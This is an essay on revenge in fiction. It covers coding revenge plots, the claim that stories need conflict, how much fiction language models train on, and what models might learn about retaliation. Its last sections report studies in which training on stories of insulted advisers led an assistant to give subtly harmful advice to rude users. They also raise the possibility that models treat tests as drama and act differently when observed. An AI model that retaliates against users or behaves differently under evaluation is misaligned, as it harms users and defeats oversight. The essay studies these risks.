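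A study of Chinese web fiction gives another reason to distrust automatic labels. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted a list of plot steps that the folklorist Vladimir Propp drew from about 100 Russian folktales. Their version has 34 steps and takes account of newer conventions such as "face-slapping", in which the hero publicly humiliates people who looked down on him. Two human experts agreed closely when they labelled passages. The researchers also asked seven language models to identify the steps in passages containing ten of them, and the best two were only 36.4% accurate. The test used very few passages and an unfamiliar list, so the models might do better with a simple question such as whether one character harms another in return for an earlier wrong.

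A model can also favour some motives over others. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted people's explanations of why an insurance employee had reported colleagues' misconduct or kept quiet, with revenge as one of the available motives. The model found a sense of duty in 51 to 78% of answers, whereas human coders in the original study found it in 33 to 46%. A model with this tendency might well code an avenger's motive as duty if he talks about what he owes the dead. The researchers addressed this by comparing only answers that the same model had coded. A similar approach to fiction could show whether thrillers contain more revenge than romances, even if the percentage for each were wrong.

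### Avengers who come to a bad end

A count of revenge plots would not show what the stories imply about revenge. Many of the most famous avengers die, including nearly all of those in the revenge tragedies of Elizabethan and Jacobean England, but a story in which the avenger dies is not necessarily a warning against revenge.

| | Story mostly approves | Story mostly condemns |
|---|---|---|
| Avenger comes off well | *Django Unchained* | "The Cask of Amontillado" |
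| Avenger is ruined | *The Spanish Tragedy* | *Moby-Dick* |

In Thomas Kyd's *The Spanish Tragedy*, from the 1580s, a judge named Hieronimo cannot get justice for his murdered son. He stages a play at court in which the killers take parts and the stabbings are real. He then kills one murderer's father, who had nothing to do with the crime, and finally himself. In the last scene, a ghost who has watched throughout promises Hieronimo a pleasant afterlife and chooses torments for his enemies, including the father. By contrast, the narrator of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Cask of Amontillado" horrifies most readers. He walls up an acquaintance alive over an unexplained insult and is still unpunished fifty years later.

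In Boston University's *From Toni Morrison to Tarantino* (2018), Kyle Wiggins, who edited a book of essays on American revenge stories, says that fictional avengers since the Second World War often have no sense of proportion. Revenge brings them no relief, so they keep retaliating, much like addicts. Readers might conclude that revenge doesn't work. But Wiggins also thinks audiences love to see people get what they deserve, and that revenge plots have to provide this pleasure even when guilt is spread across a whole company or social system. He thinks Quentin Tarantino's films mock viewers' appetite for punishment while inviting them to enjoy the violence. Two coders could easily disagree about whether such a film approves of revenge.

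Wiggins describes tendencies in selected works, and there seem to be no figures for how many revenge stories approve of the avenger and how many condemn him. Existing measures can't supply them. In the scoring system used by Grizzard and colleagues, a film's score rises when a hero kills a very bad villain. It also rises when a main character becomes a monster in pursuit of revenge and is destroyed by it; that character would contribute 3 × −2 × −2, or 12 points. The 73% can therefore include both films that celebrate revenge and films that condemn it.

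## Does a story need conflict, and does conflict need revenge?

Writing teachers often say every story needs conflict. Most stories have a character who wants something and has trouble getting it, though some good ones don't. There is less support for the idea that characters have to clash with each other, since readers in two recent experiments liked stories no better when the characters were ruder to each other. A story can have plenty of either kind of conflict without anyone taking revenge.

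### How a rule about tragedy spread to other stories

In *Does Conflictual Dialogue Improve a Story?*, Berks and Williams (2026) trace the modern Western version of the rule to the German philosopher Georg Hegel. Hegel, writing in the early nineteenth century, thought that a tragedy advances through collisions between the hero's will and whatever opposes it, and ends when the opposing forces reach some resolution.

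In the 1890s the French critic Ferdinand Brunetière turned this idea into a law of the theatre. John Howard Lawson repeats Brunetière's comparison of a novel with a play in *Theory and Technique of Playwriting and Screenwriting*. The hero of the novel *Gil Blas* wants to live, and to live agreeably if he can, which Brunetière did not count as having a will. Brunetière thought a play needed a hero like Figaro in *The Marriage of Figaro*, who wants to keep a count away from his fiancée and invents a new scheme whenever one fails.

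The law was supposed to explain how plays differ from other kinds of storytelling. The American critic Brander Matthews, who in *Playwrights on Playmaking* claimed some of the credit for its wide acceptance, also described it that way. On a strict reading, a novel could do without conflict. But novelists and screenwriters now get similar advice. Lajos Egri wanted conflict to build to a high point and then resolve, and Robert McKee, in his screenwriting manuals, teaches writers to set a hero with a goal against antagonists and obstacles. In *Everything Is About Conflict*, an episode of the podcast Writing Excuses, the hosts recommend that each scene reflect the story's overall conflict and each conversation reflect the conflict of its scene.

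Some critics doubted the rule even for plays. William Archer, whom Lawson quotes, pointed out that the lovers in the balcony scene of *Romeo and Juliet* don't clash, because they want the same thing. Lawson replied that they are defying other people, who don't have to be on stage. Archer preferred to define drama by crisis. Lawson thought this was too broad, since an earthquake is a crisis but becomes dramatic only through what people do about it.

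Archer and Lawson were partly talking about different things, which Berks and Williams call structural and dramatic conflict. Structural conflict consists of a character's goal, the obstacles to it, and a plot that brings them together. Dramatic conflict is the clash the writer then shows, such as a quarrel or a fight. In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the imprisoned Dantès wants to get out and the walls are in his way, so there is structural conflict even when he is having a friendly talk with the old priest from the next cell. Two guests who insult each other over dinner provide dramatic conflict, even if nothing in the plot depends on who wins.

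### An experiment with ruder dialogue

Writers sometimes add a clash because a scene is dull, though in theory the goal and its obstacles should make the clash interesting. Raymond Chandler recalled that when crime writers like him were in doubt, they had a man come through a door holding a gun. It could get silly, he wrote, but that didn't seem to matter. If he was right, audiences enjoy a clash for its own sake, and the appeal of revenge plots might come partly from the hostility, whether or not anyone deserved it.

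Berks and Williams tested this idea by writing neutral and adversarial versions of the dialogue in a fantasy, a romantic comedy and a crime story. In the fantasy, Lo min wants to be able to fly, and he and his companion Shaggor have to climb a giant pillar to reach a wizard whom weapons cannot hurt. The goal, the pillar and the ending are the same in both versions. In the neutral version, Lo min reminds Shaggor that weapons won't hurt the wizard and warns him that the climb is tricky, and Shaggor reluctantly leaves his sword behind. In the adversarial version, Lo min accuses Shaggor of forgetting, hints that he wants the sword because he is afraid, and gets a glare in return.

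A pilot study with 23 readers compared three levels of hostility. Rude behaviour alone raised readers' ratings of conflict between the characters by 0.48 points, which was not statistically significant. Also giving the characters a reason to quarrel, such as disliking each other, raised the ratings by 1.35 points over the neutral version. The main experiments therefore used both changes together.

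Each participant read two different stories, one in each version. The first experiment had 47 participants after exclusions, fewer than the 59 the researchers wanted, and they gave their ratings straight after the dialogue. The second had 194 participants, just short of its target of 199, and they rated the whole story.

| Average rating | Scale | Neutral | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
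| Conflict between characters | 1–5 | 2.34 | 3.32 |
| Story quality | 6–30 | 19.28 | 18.89 |
| Entertainment | 1–5 | 2.98 | 3.02 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Conflict between characters | 1–7 | 3.88 | 4.69 |
| Story quality | 1–5 | 3.38 | 3.31 |
| Overall audience response | 12–84 | 40.88 | 40.49 |
| Enjoyment | 3–21 | 13.71 | 13.51 |
| Suspense | 3–21 | 9.54 | 9.71 |
| Boredom | 1–7 | 3.60 | 3.63 |

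Readers noticed the extra conflict in both experiments, but no other difference in the table is statistically significant. This could mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. For the overall response in the second experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.54 points to a gain of 1.76. Adversarial dialogue might therefore have helped these stories a little, but a gain of more than about two points on the 12-to-84 scale is unlikely.

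But the quarrels were fairly mild. Berks and Williams describe the increase in perceived conflict as large to very large, but the differences were 0.61 and 0.41 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call medium and small to medium. In the second experiment, even the adversarial stories scored 4.69 out of 7 for conflict, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether sniping improves a story than about whether a furious argument would.

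The researchers also deliberately avoided changing how likeable the characters were or letting one of them win the quarrel. Affective disposition theory, which ties enjoyment to how characters fare, gives no reason to expect much pleasure from an argument that nobody wins. Berks and Williams suggest that writers let a likeable character win a verbal contest against a disagreeable one.

They also compare their result with research on media violence, which has mostly not found that more violence makes audiences enjoy a story more. Together, these findings make it less likely that people enjoy retributive plots just because the characters are hostile to each other. Who gets hurt and what that person has done seem to matter more.

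### Why earlier experiments found that conflict helps

Berks and Williams found only three earlier experiments that varied the conflict in a story and measured how people reacted. In all three, people preferred stories with more conflict: high "emotional conflict" in Diener and Woody (1981), high stakes for the goal in Brewer and Lichtenstein (1981), and significant obstacles to the goal in Jose (1988).

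These results are compatible with the new ones if readers care more about the goal and the obstacles to it than about how rudely people speak. Brewer and Lichtenstein seem to have changed the structural conflict, and Jose to have changed both kinds. Berks and Williams did not change the structural conflict, so their readers had the same reason to keep reading in both versions. If Shaggor had been so offended by the remark about his courage that he went home with the only rope, the insult would have made it harder for Lo min to reach the wizard, and readers might have cared about it more.

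No one has tested this explanation directly. The older studies didn't clearly separate the two kinds of conflict, and Berks and Williams didn't check that their changes left the structural conflict untouched. A better experiment would make the pillar easy or hard to climb, make the climbers friendly or hostile, and compare all four combinations. It could also include a story in which Lo min wants nothing. Without such a story, these experiments can show that more of one kind of conflict seems to help, but not that a story needs conflict.

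### Stories that do without a central conflict

Critics of the rule that every story needs conflict often look for counterexamples in East Asia. Kishōtenketsu is the Japanese name for a form that began in Chinese poetry and also exists in Korea. It has four parts, which are an introduction, a development, a turn and a conclusion. In *The Moon Is Beautiful Tonight*, published in The Millions, a writer offers this tradition as an explanation after workshop friends complained that the writer's stories had no conflict.

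SLCC's *The East Asian Four-Part Plot Structure*, a teaching page from an American college, explains the form with a short poem about someone travelling at night. In the last line, snow piles up on the traveller's sleeves, and the reader realises that the "snow" is moonlight. The traveller has no opponent and isn't trying to overcome anything, and the pleasure comes from seeing how the parts fit together.

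Novels can work in a similar way. Oh (2025), in *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing*, discusses Emi Yagi's *Diary of a Void*, whose heroine, Ms Shibata, is tired of cleaning up after the men at her office and falsely tells them she is pregnant. The lie lets her get home before dark and eventually take maternity leave, and she keeps it going mostly by doing what her colleagues and a pregnancy app expect of her. Ms Shibata never reaches the moment that Egri thought a writer should find, when a character is "not only ready, but eager to fight". She has a grievance against her colleagues, but she describes the lie as "a little experiment" and does not set out to make them suffer.

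A defender of the rule can answer that *Diary of a Void* does have conflict, because Ms Shibata has a secret that her colleagues might discover. This is a fair answer, much like Lawson's about Romeo and Juliet, but it is harder to give for the hero of Eto Mori's *Colorful*, another of Oh's examples. He is a dead soul whom heaven sends back to earth in the body of Makoto, a boy who has attempted suicide, and he spends much of the book uninterested in the task he has been given. The story moves forward as he gradually learns about Makoto's life and then discovers that he is Makoto himself.

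If defenders of the rule count a reader's curiosity as conflict, the rule no longer requires a fight, an enemy or even an obstacle. They can then include the tension readers of *Colorful* feel because they want to know the truth, and the brief puzzlement of the poem's readers at the snow, but almost anything worth reading will have conflict in this sense. Lawson's claim was narrower and more useful. He required a conscious will strong enough to bring the struggle to a crisis, and he said he was describing the modern theatre, not laying down eternal laws.

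Kishōtenketsu stories can include conflict, though none of the form's four parts requires it, according to Mythic Scribes, a website for writers. Henry Lien's book on the form, *Spring, Summer, Asteroid, Bird* (reviewed in World Literature Today), uses the South Korean film *Parasite* as an example. In the film's climax, a man whose wife has died after a fight with another family attacks that family with a knife at a garden party. Oh also warns against treating the form as typically Japanese, since Japanese writers use other structures and Western writers have used elements of this one.

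The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin objected from within Western fiction to the rule that a story needs conflict. In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction*, she imagines prehistoric people who live mainly on gathered seeds and roots but tell stories about hunting mammoths. She thinks writers have learned from the hunters' stories to shape a plot like a spear, flying straight at its target. She prefers to think of a novel as a bag that holds people and things in relation to one another, and she calls "the reduction of narrative to conflict" absurd.

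But Le Guin accepts that struggle may be a necessary part of a story, and she admits that it is hard to make gathering oats as gripping as a man impaled on a tusk. Her essay is therefore a better argument against making conflict the point of every story than against including it. Even the mammoth hunt isn't a revenge story, since the mammoth has done nothing to the hunters before they attack it.

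### One stolen bakery, four endings

Suppose we accept the traditional rule and give a story a goal and serious obstacles. Ana and Victor own a bakery together. Victor forges her signature, takes over the business and changes the locks. Ana wants the bakery back, but he has the papers, the money and a good lawyer, and her savings will run out by Christmas. The story could end in at least four ways:

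| Ending | What happens | Is Victor harmed for what he did? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Ana burns down the bakery with Victor's savings inside | Yes, by Ana |
| Law | A handwriting expert exposes the forgery, and a court returns Ana's share | Only if the court also punishes him |
| Reconciliation | Victor admits that he was hiding gambling debts, gives back her share and earns her trust again | No |
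| Escape | Ana leaves with her recipes and opens a shop in another town | No |

Until the last few pages, Ana has the same goal and faces the same obstacles in every version. Evidence that readers like high stakes and serious obstacles therefore doesn't favour one ending over another. Revenge doesn't give Ana what she wanted, because the bakery is gone. The legal ending makes the plot retributive if Victor goes to prison, but not if the judge only orders him to return what he took.

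Readers who dislike Victor may still want him to suffer, and may be annoyed to see him prosper after Ana leaves town. But this wish comes from their dislike, which a writer can reduce without making the plot any less tense. Victor could have stolen the bakery to pay for his daughter's operation. Or Ana could lose it to a flood, since Lawson's definition of dramatic conflict includes struggles against nature. She would have just as much trouble getting it back, but no person to take revenge on.

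A revenge story can also have little struggle. In Poe's "The Cask of Amontillado", the victim willingly follows his murderer into the vaults, hoping to taste some sherry, and is too astonished to resist when the murderer chains him up. The story is frightening because the reader sees what is coming before the victim does.

Still, revenge is a convenient way to meet the traditional requirements. A wrong gives the hero a goal, a powerful enemy provides the obstacles, and the enemy's death makes a clear ending. A writer may choose revenge for these reasons, even if the audience would have enjoyed a story about a lawsuit or a flood just as much. So even a reliable count of revenge plots would be a poor measure of how much audiences want to see people suffer.

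## How much fiction do language models read?

Fiction probably makes up a few per cent or less of the text in a recent open corpus (one whose makers publish its contents). The share was much higher for some early language models, one of which learned only from novels. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't say how much fiction they use.

### From 7,000 novels to pirated libraries

In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes the collection as representative of commercial fiction in the early 2010s, with popular genres such as romance and fantasy. Researchers liked it partly because it contained whole books with the sentences in order. Google then trained its BERT model on BookCorpus and Wikipedia combined, and novels made up roughly a quarter of the text.

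Later developers used far more books, many of them pirated. Meta trained its 2023 model, LLaMA, partly on the Books3 collection. For *Revealed*, an article in The Atlantic, the journalist Alex Reisner identified about 170,000 of the collection's titles and found that roughly a third were fiction. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) checked Books3 for 593 bestselling novels and found 59% of those from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s.

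LibGen, a pirate library, is larger still. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites a count of about 746,000 fiction titles and 1.9 million nonfiction titles, so 28% are fiction. Novels dated after 2000 outnumber older ones by about ten to one, so *The Count of Monte Cristo* is not typical of the collection. A judge in a copyright case noted that Anthropic had obtained about five million books through LibGen and two million from another pirate site. Court documents also describe the company cutting up and scanning millions of printed books. But the number of books a company has doesn't show what fraction of its training text comes from them.

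For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, puts that fraction at 16%. This allows a rough estimate:

fiction's share of the corpus = books' share × fiction's share of the books

0.16 × 0.33 ≈ 0.05

About 5% of GPT-3's training text would then be fiction from books. The least certain figure in this estimate is the 0.33, which comes from Books3, because OpenAI never published a list of the books it used for GPT-3. If they were nearly all novels, as in BookCorpus, the share would be close to 16%. Specialists disagree about which collections OpenAI used. Chakrabarty and Dhillon list BookCorpus among GPT-3's sources, while Elkins names two collections, "Books1" and "Books2", whose contents are unknown.

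The sum also leaves out every story that isn't in a book. The web text in a training corpus includes fan fiction, film scripts, plot summaries, reviews, and forum posts in which people describe getting even with a boss or a former partner.

### Stories among the web pages

Recent corpora consist mostly of web pages, and *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured what kinds of page they contain. The researchers took 200 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, after removing junk and duplicates. A large language model sorted a sample of the pages into 24 formats, and the researchers trained a small model on those labels to sort the rest. One format, "creative writing", covered pages consisting of a short story, chapters from a novel, a poem or song lyrics.

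Developers usually filter web text further, so Wettig and colleagues also looked at what two popular filters keep. One favours educational pages, and the other favours pages that resemble a reference set of mostly conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Cleaned web text | After the educational filter | After the conversation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
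| Transcripts, including films | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The choice of filter can therefore change the amount of fiction fourfold, even if the developer never considers fiction. The percentages are also inexact. The small model agreed with the large one on about 92% of the pages where the large one was confident. If it mislabelled one in a hundred pages of other kinds as creative writing, those errors would account for half of the 1.9%.

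Comment sections and forums supply more than four times as much text as creative writing, and personal blogs supply twelve times as much. Most of this text has nothing to do with revenge, but some of it records real quarrels, the other possible source of vindictiveness in a corpus. The categories don't show how much fan fiction or plot summary there is, because fan fiction is grouped with other creative writing, and plot summaries can appear in reviews, blogs or encyclopedia articles.

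*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a complete recent corpus, the one behind an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.9% from computer code. The rest is mathematics, scientific papers and a sliver of Wikipedia. There is no separate source of novels. The developers sorted the web pages by topic but not by format, so the amount of fiction has to be estimated from the figures of Wettig and colleagues:

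0.761 × 0.019 ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4%, or between 1% and 4% if the filtered figures in the table are a better guide. The Olmo developers used a quality filter much like the conversation filter, which would raise the share, but they also gave extra weight to science and software, which would probably lower it.

At three-quarters of a word per token, 1.4% of such a corpus is more than 60 billion words, the equivalent of more than 600,000 novels of 100,000 words each. If one story in five were about revenge, which is only a guess, revenge fiction would make up about 0.3% of the corpus and fill well over 100,000 novels. Olmo 3's training data probably included more revenge fiction than anyone could read.

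### What the leading companies disclose

These figures may not apply to the models most people use. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents in response, but neither named the specific datasets behind its models. The law requires little more than that. According to the think tank LawAI, developers must disclose details such as the general sources of the data and its approximate size, which they can give as a range. Another developer, xAI, sued over the law.

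European Union law also requires a public summary of training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. A summary might not help much in estimating the amount of fiction, because "books" or "licensed publications" could mean novels or textbooks.

### Two versions of BERT

Even an exact percentage wouldn't show how fiction affects a model. Roland and So tested this by training two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia articles, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, which was roughly the mixture used for the original BERT. The researchers didn't train a version on novels alone because much of what it learned would have been ordinary English grammar, which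 a model can learn just as well from Wikipedia.

BERT learns by guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Roland and So set aside a tenth of the articles and a tenth of the novels before training, then hid words in 100-word passages from them.

| Hidden words in | Measure | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Correct guesses | 65% | 63% |
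| | Loss | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels | Correct guesses | 54% | 66% |
| | Loss | 2.38 | 1.66 |

Lower loss means better prediction. The drop of about 0.7 on novels means that the version trained partly on fiction typically gave the right word about twice the probability that the other version did. Training on novels would be expected to help a model predict novels, so the more interesting question is which words it predicted better.

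In Roland and So's Wikipedia test, training on novels made the model slightly worse overall, but it did consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she", "him" and "them". Others related to thought ("know", "want"), conversation ("say", "asks") or possibility ("could", "would"). It did worse on proper names, including "michelle" and "ronnie". Roland and So conclude that fiction helps the model keep track of a person through a passage, because "she" makes sense only if the text has already established who she is. This explanation is plausible for the pronouns, but the model also improved on "scorer" and the pound sign, which have no obvious connection with characters.

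The researchers then had both versions write sentences by repeatedly hiding a word and filling it in again until none of the starting text was left. In a sample of fifty, the Wikipedia version wrote about election dates, nesting birds and chart positions. About half the sentences from the mixed version contained dialogue, and another quarter described what a character was doing or feeling. One of them reads, "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people and killing the culprits." It makes little sense, but the speaker has a grievance and blames the listener for it.

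Finally, Roland and So searched the unseen novels for the passages where training with fiction had helped most, and read the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character. In a romance called *The Courage to Love*, for example, a man visiting a woman in hospital clenches his jaw, and she can tell from this that he wants to argue. Nearly all the passages came at a turning point in the story, and the researchers found them full of conflict between characters or relief from it. Most included a man and a woman, often with one exerting power over the other.

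Roland and So take this as evidence that fiction teaches the model about people who have intentions and act on them, often against each other. Their evidence about conflict is weaker than their evidence about people, because they didn't report how many ordinary passages from the same novels contain a conflict or a turning point. In commercial fiction, that number may be high. A fair test would have readers judge a mix of top-ranked and random passages without knowing which were which.

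It is also unclear whether the novels had these effects because they were fiction. Wikipedia has hardly any dialogue and rarely addresses the reader as "you", so almost any conversational text might have improved results on the same words. Replacing the 500 million words of novels with forum threads or interview transcripts would help separate the effect of fictional characters from that of informal English.

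BERT is small and old by today's standards, and it fills in missing words rather than holding a conversation. Novels made up a quarter of the mixed version's training text, many times the share estimated for Olmo 3, whose corpus also has plenty of forum posts from which a model can learn pronouns. Roland and So did not test retaliation, and nothing in their experiment suggests that BERT favoured avengers over people who forgive.

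### Whether developers depend on novels

Elkins thinks developers need modern fiction badly because they have taken risks to get it. Out-of-copyright novels such as *Jane Eyre* are free to download, but Meta used Books3 even though an internal memo rated the legal risk "medium-high" and one engineer was uneasy about downloading pirated books on a company laptop. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The collections also mix prize-winning novels with erotica and fantasy tie-ins, so Elkins doubts that developers wanted fine prose. She suggests that fiction is valuable because it follows events from a private feeling to an action to its social consequences, and because it shows characters discovering that they have misjudged each other.

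If she is right, revenge stories would be unusually good training material, since they trace a grievance from the first injury to the last consequence. But the argument from legal risk is stronger for books in general than for novels. Two-thirds of Books3 is nonfiction, and a developer who wanted only the histories and textbooks would have received the novels too. Elkins quotes an internal statement at Meta that books matter more than web data, but that statement isn't specific to fiction.

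Some evidence, however, makes it doubtful that a developer needs much fiction to do well on standard tests. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of web pages, then used the results to predict the best mixture for two tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted best mixture contained 0.3% creative writing, down from 1.9%. Olmo 3's larger base model, which was trained without a dedicated source of novels, came within a few points of strong rivals in mathematics and general knowledge. These results are weaker evidence against Elkins's idea that fiction helps a model to follow people's motives, because the tests hardly measure that ability.

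The other half of what Elkins calls the "AI-Fiction Paradox" is that models trained on so many novels still write fiction badly. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that further training can change this, at least for short passages. They asked trained writers and three language models to imitate fifty well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. One author's books contain very little text compared with a pretraining corpus, so a little fiction late in training can change a model's writing a great deal.

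## What could a model learn about retaliation from stories?

A model trained on many revenge stories could learn that fictional characters retaliate, that real people retaliate, that a sympathetic character is right to retaliate and enjoys it, or that an AI assistant should retaliate. It has to learn something about how characters behave to predict fiction well, and that knowledge is harmless. The other lessons are more worrying, and different kinds of text would teach them.

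### Four lessons in one story

In the version of the bakery story, Ana burns down the shop with Victor's savings inside. From this plot, a model can learn that a cheated character who buys petrol will probably use it soon, without having to conclude that cheated people outside thrillers do the same.

| What the model learns | Text that could teach it | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in stories retaliate | Novels, film scripts, fan fiction | It writes convincing avengers |
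| People retaliate | News, court reports, forum posts about getting even, and novels if the model treats them as evidence about life | It overestimates how often cheated business partners take revenge |
| A sympathetic character is right to retaliate, and it feels good | Narration that approves of the avenger, readers' comments | It encourages a wronged user to get even |
| An AI assistant should retaliate | Stories about resentful AIs, or about avengers who otherwise resemble the assistant | It harms a user who insults it |

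An author can show approval of Ana's arson without arguing that it is right, for example by ending the book with her sleeping well for the first time in months and the neighbours bringing wine. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some reason to think that models pick up attitudes from such narration. The researchers trained a model on 4,000 short stories about people who helped others with spreadsheets or comforted them in a crisis. The helpers never said which they preferred, but their posture and gestures suggested it. When later made to choose between the two kinds of task, the model chose spreadsheets 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to like them, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. However, these stories conveyed the characters' own feelings about their work, and models may not pick up a narrator's approval of a crime as easily.

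Readers' comments could teach approval of retaliation more directly. Someone who writes "he had it coming, best ending in years" under a review is a real person giving an opinion, so a model that discounted everything in novels would have no reason to discount the comment. But the comment is only evidence that readers enjoy such endings, which is true. The same corpus will also include many comments from people who say that revenge is wrong in real life.

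Few documents recommend that AI assistants take revenge, so a model would have to get that idea by analogy. Tariq Ali and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggest that models may copy the human habit of answering good treatment with good and bad with bad. They add that nobody knows whether a model is more likely to imitate the humans or the AIs in its training text. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. If that result holds up, stories about vengeful humans, such as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, may matter as much as stories about murderous computers, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

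### Why genre matters more than the average

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which one person wrongs another. The victim retaliates in half of the 600 fictional passages and in a tenth of the 400 factual ones.

pooled rate = (300 + 40) ÷ 1,000 = 34%

A model that could not tell novels from news would do best to assign retaliation a probability of 34%, which is too low for novels and too high for news. A model that can tell them apart can assign 50% for novels and 10% for news. This lowers its average loss in predicting whether the victim retaliates from about 0.64 to 0.55, so pretraining favours learning to distinguish the two.

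Even small, older models can recognise genre to some extent. In *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), two of them, without training for the task, picked the correct genre of fiction excerpts from a list 57% and 44% of the time. Telling a novel from a bank's letter to a customer should be easier than telling historical fiction from fantasy.

A conversation with an assistant is neither a novel nor a news report. Let *w* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the model gives to reading its situation as a story. Then

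predicted retaliation = 50% × *w* + 10% × (1 − *w*) = 10% + 40% × *w*

| *w* | Predicted retaliation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 34% |
| 1 | 50% |

Every row uses the same corpus. The model predicts the pooled rate only when *w* is 0.6, which is fiction's share of the passages and therefore the sensible guess for a model with no clues about genre. If the developers delete 500 of the 600 fiction passages, the pooled rate drops to 18%, but a model that keeps giving the story reading a weight of 0.25 will still predict 20%.

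Deleting fiction would probably lower *w* as well, since a model that has seen fewer stories has less reason to expect one. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of a story = (fiction passages ÷ factual passages) ÷ (how many times commoner the clues are in factual text)

With the full corpus and clues that are 4.5 times as common in factual text, the odds of fiction are 1.5 ÷ 4.5, or one to three, so *w* is 0.25. Deleting five-sixths of the fiction lowers *w* to about 0.05 and predicted retaliation to about 12%. If the developers instead keep every novel and the conversation contains clues that are 100 times as common in factual text, predicted retaliation falls below 11%. Clear signs that a situation is real can therefore lower predicted retaliation more than deleting most of the fiction does.

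Some training methods, such as inoculation prompting, rely on a similar effect. Developers take training examples that contain an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction that asks for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the model may then learn to produce the behaviour only when something in the context calls for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. A chapter heading or a novelist's style might work like the instruction, by marking the revenge as part of a performance.

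There are also reasons *w* might stay well above zero. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used a broad definition of fiction and classified 34% of 573,453 English-language conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as fiction. A user who wants a thriller should get a convincing avenger. The danger is that a model will also treat real work as a story, such as handling the accounts of a user whose supplier has cheated her. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model simulates a plot around the assistant, who might start out helpful and go bad like the hero of *Breaking Bad*. Anthropic has also found that a model may treat a test as a drama, in which case the test would show what the model predicts a character would do rather than what the model would do at work.

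The formula describes what a model predicts a person in the passage will do. Post-training may make the assistant itself retaliate much less often than that, whatever the value of *w*.

### The avenger as a role model

An assistant may be more likely to imitate a heroic avenger than a villain, though people who worry about fiction in training data often think of villains. Developers train assistants to be helpful, polite and knowledgeable, and many avengers have these traits, which villains tend not to keep for long. Ana is hard-working and kind to her customers until the last chapter. The Count of Monte Cristo has beautiful manners, speaks several languages and rescues an honest shipowner from bankruptcy before he starts ruining people.

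*Story Imprinting* tested whether this kind of resemblance matters. The researchers trained a model on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters talked about bees and the dismissive ones talked about crows. A second set of stories swapped the animals. The assistant later adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. In a similar experiment, it picked up habits from characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters linked to less prestigious ones. Education or status may therefore matter as well as kindness, which could make a model more likely to adopt habits from a character like the Count.

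The experiment closest to a revenge story used stories about helpful advisers who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. When 100 of 6,000 training stories followed this pattern, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. So the advisers' general decency did not stop the model from learning their one bad habit, and may have helped the habit spread.

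The same reasoning also casts doubt on whether avengers matter much. If assistants come to behave like the characters who resemble them most, they should behave like fictional nurses, teachers, butlers and librarians, who mostly don't take revenge. There are probably more of these characters than avengers, and they spend more of their time answering questions. Also, unlike novels, the stories in the experiment had hardly any plot, and each was about someone giving advice, which is an assistant's job. When the researchers trained a base model on the stories mixed with text resembling a pretraining corpus, the habits transferred much less.

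Models also seem reluctant to take revenge when they play characters from existing stories. *ANIMASK* (2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. It then compared 3,846 decisions with what each model did without the character's personality. The characters remained recognisable, but the stories became flatter and emotionally cooler than the originals and left their tensions unresolved. Where a model's own inclination differed from the character's, the model's was more cautious. A model playing the Count might therefore never ruin his enemies. But this caution doesn't show that the model learned nothing from the role, and further training could change its inclinations.

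Reinforcement learning might also erase habits a model has copied from stories, since it rewards results and revenge seldom helps with a task. Ali and his co-author consider this an open question. They note that a habit that disappears in training might return in situations the training did not cover.

### A proposed experiment

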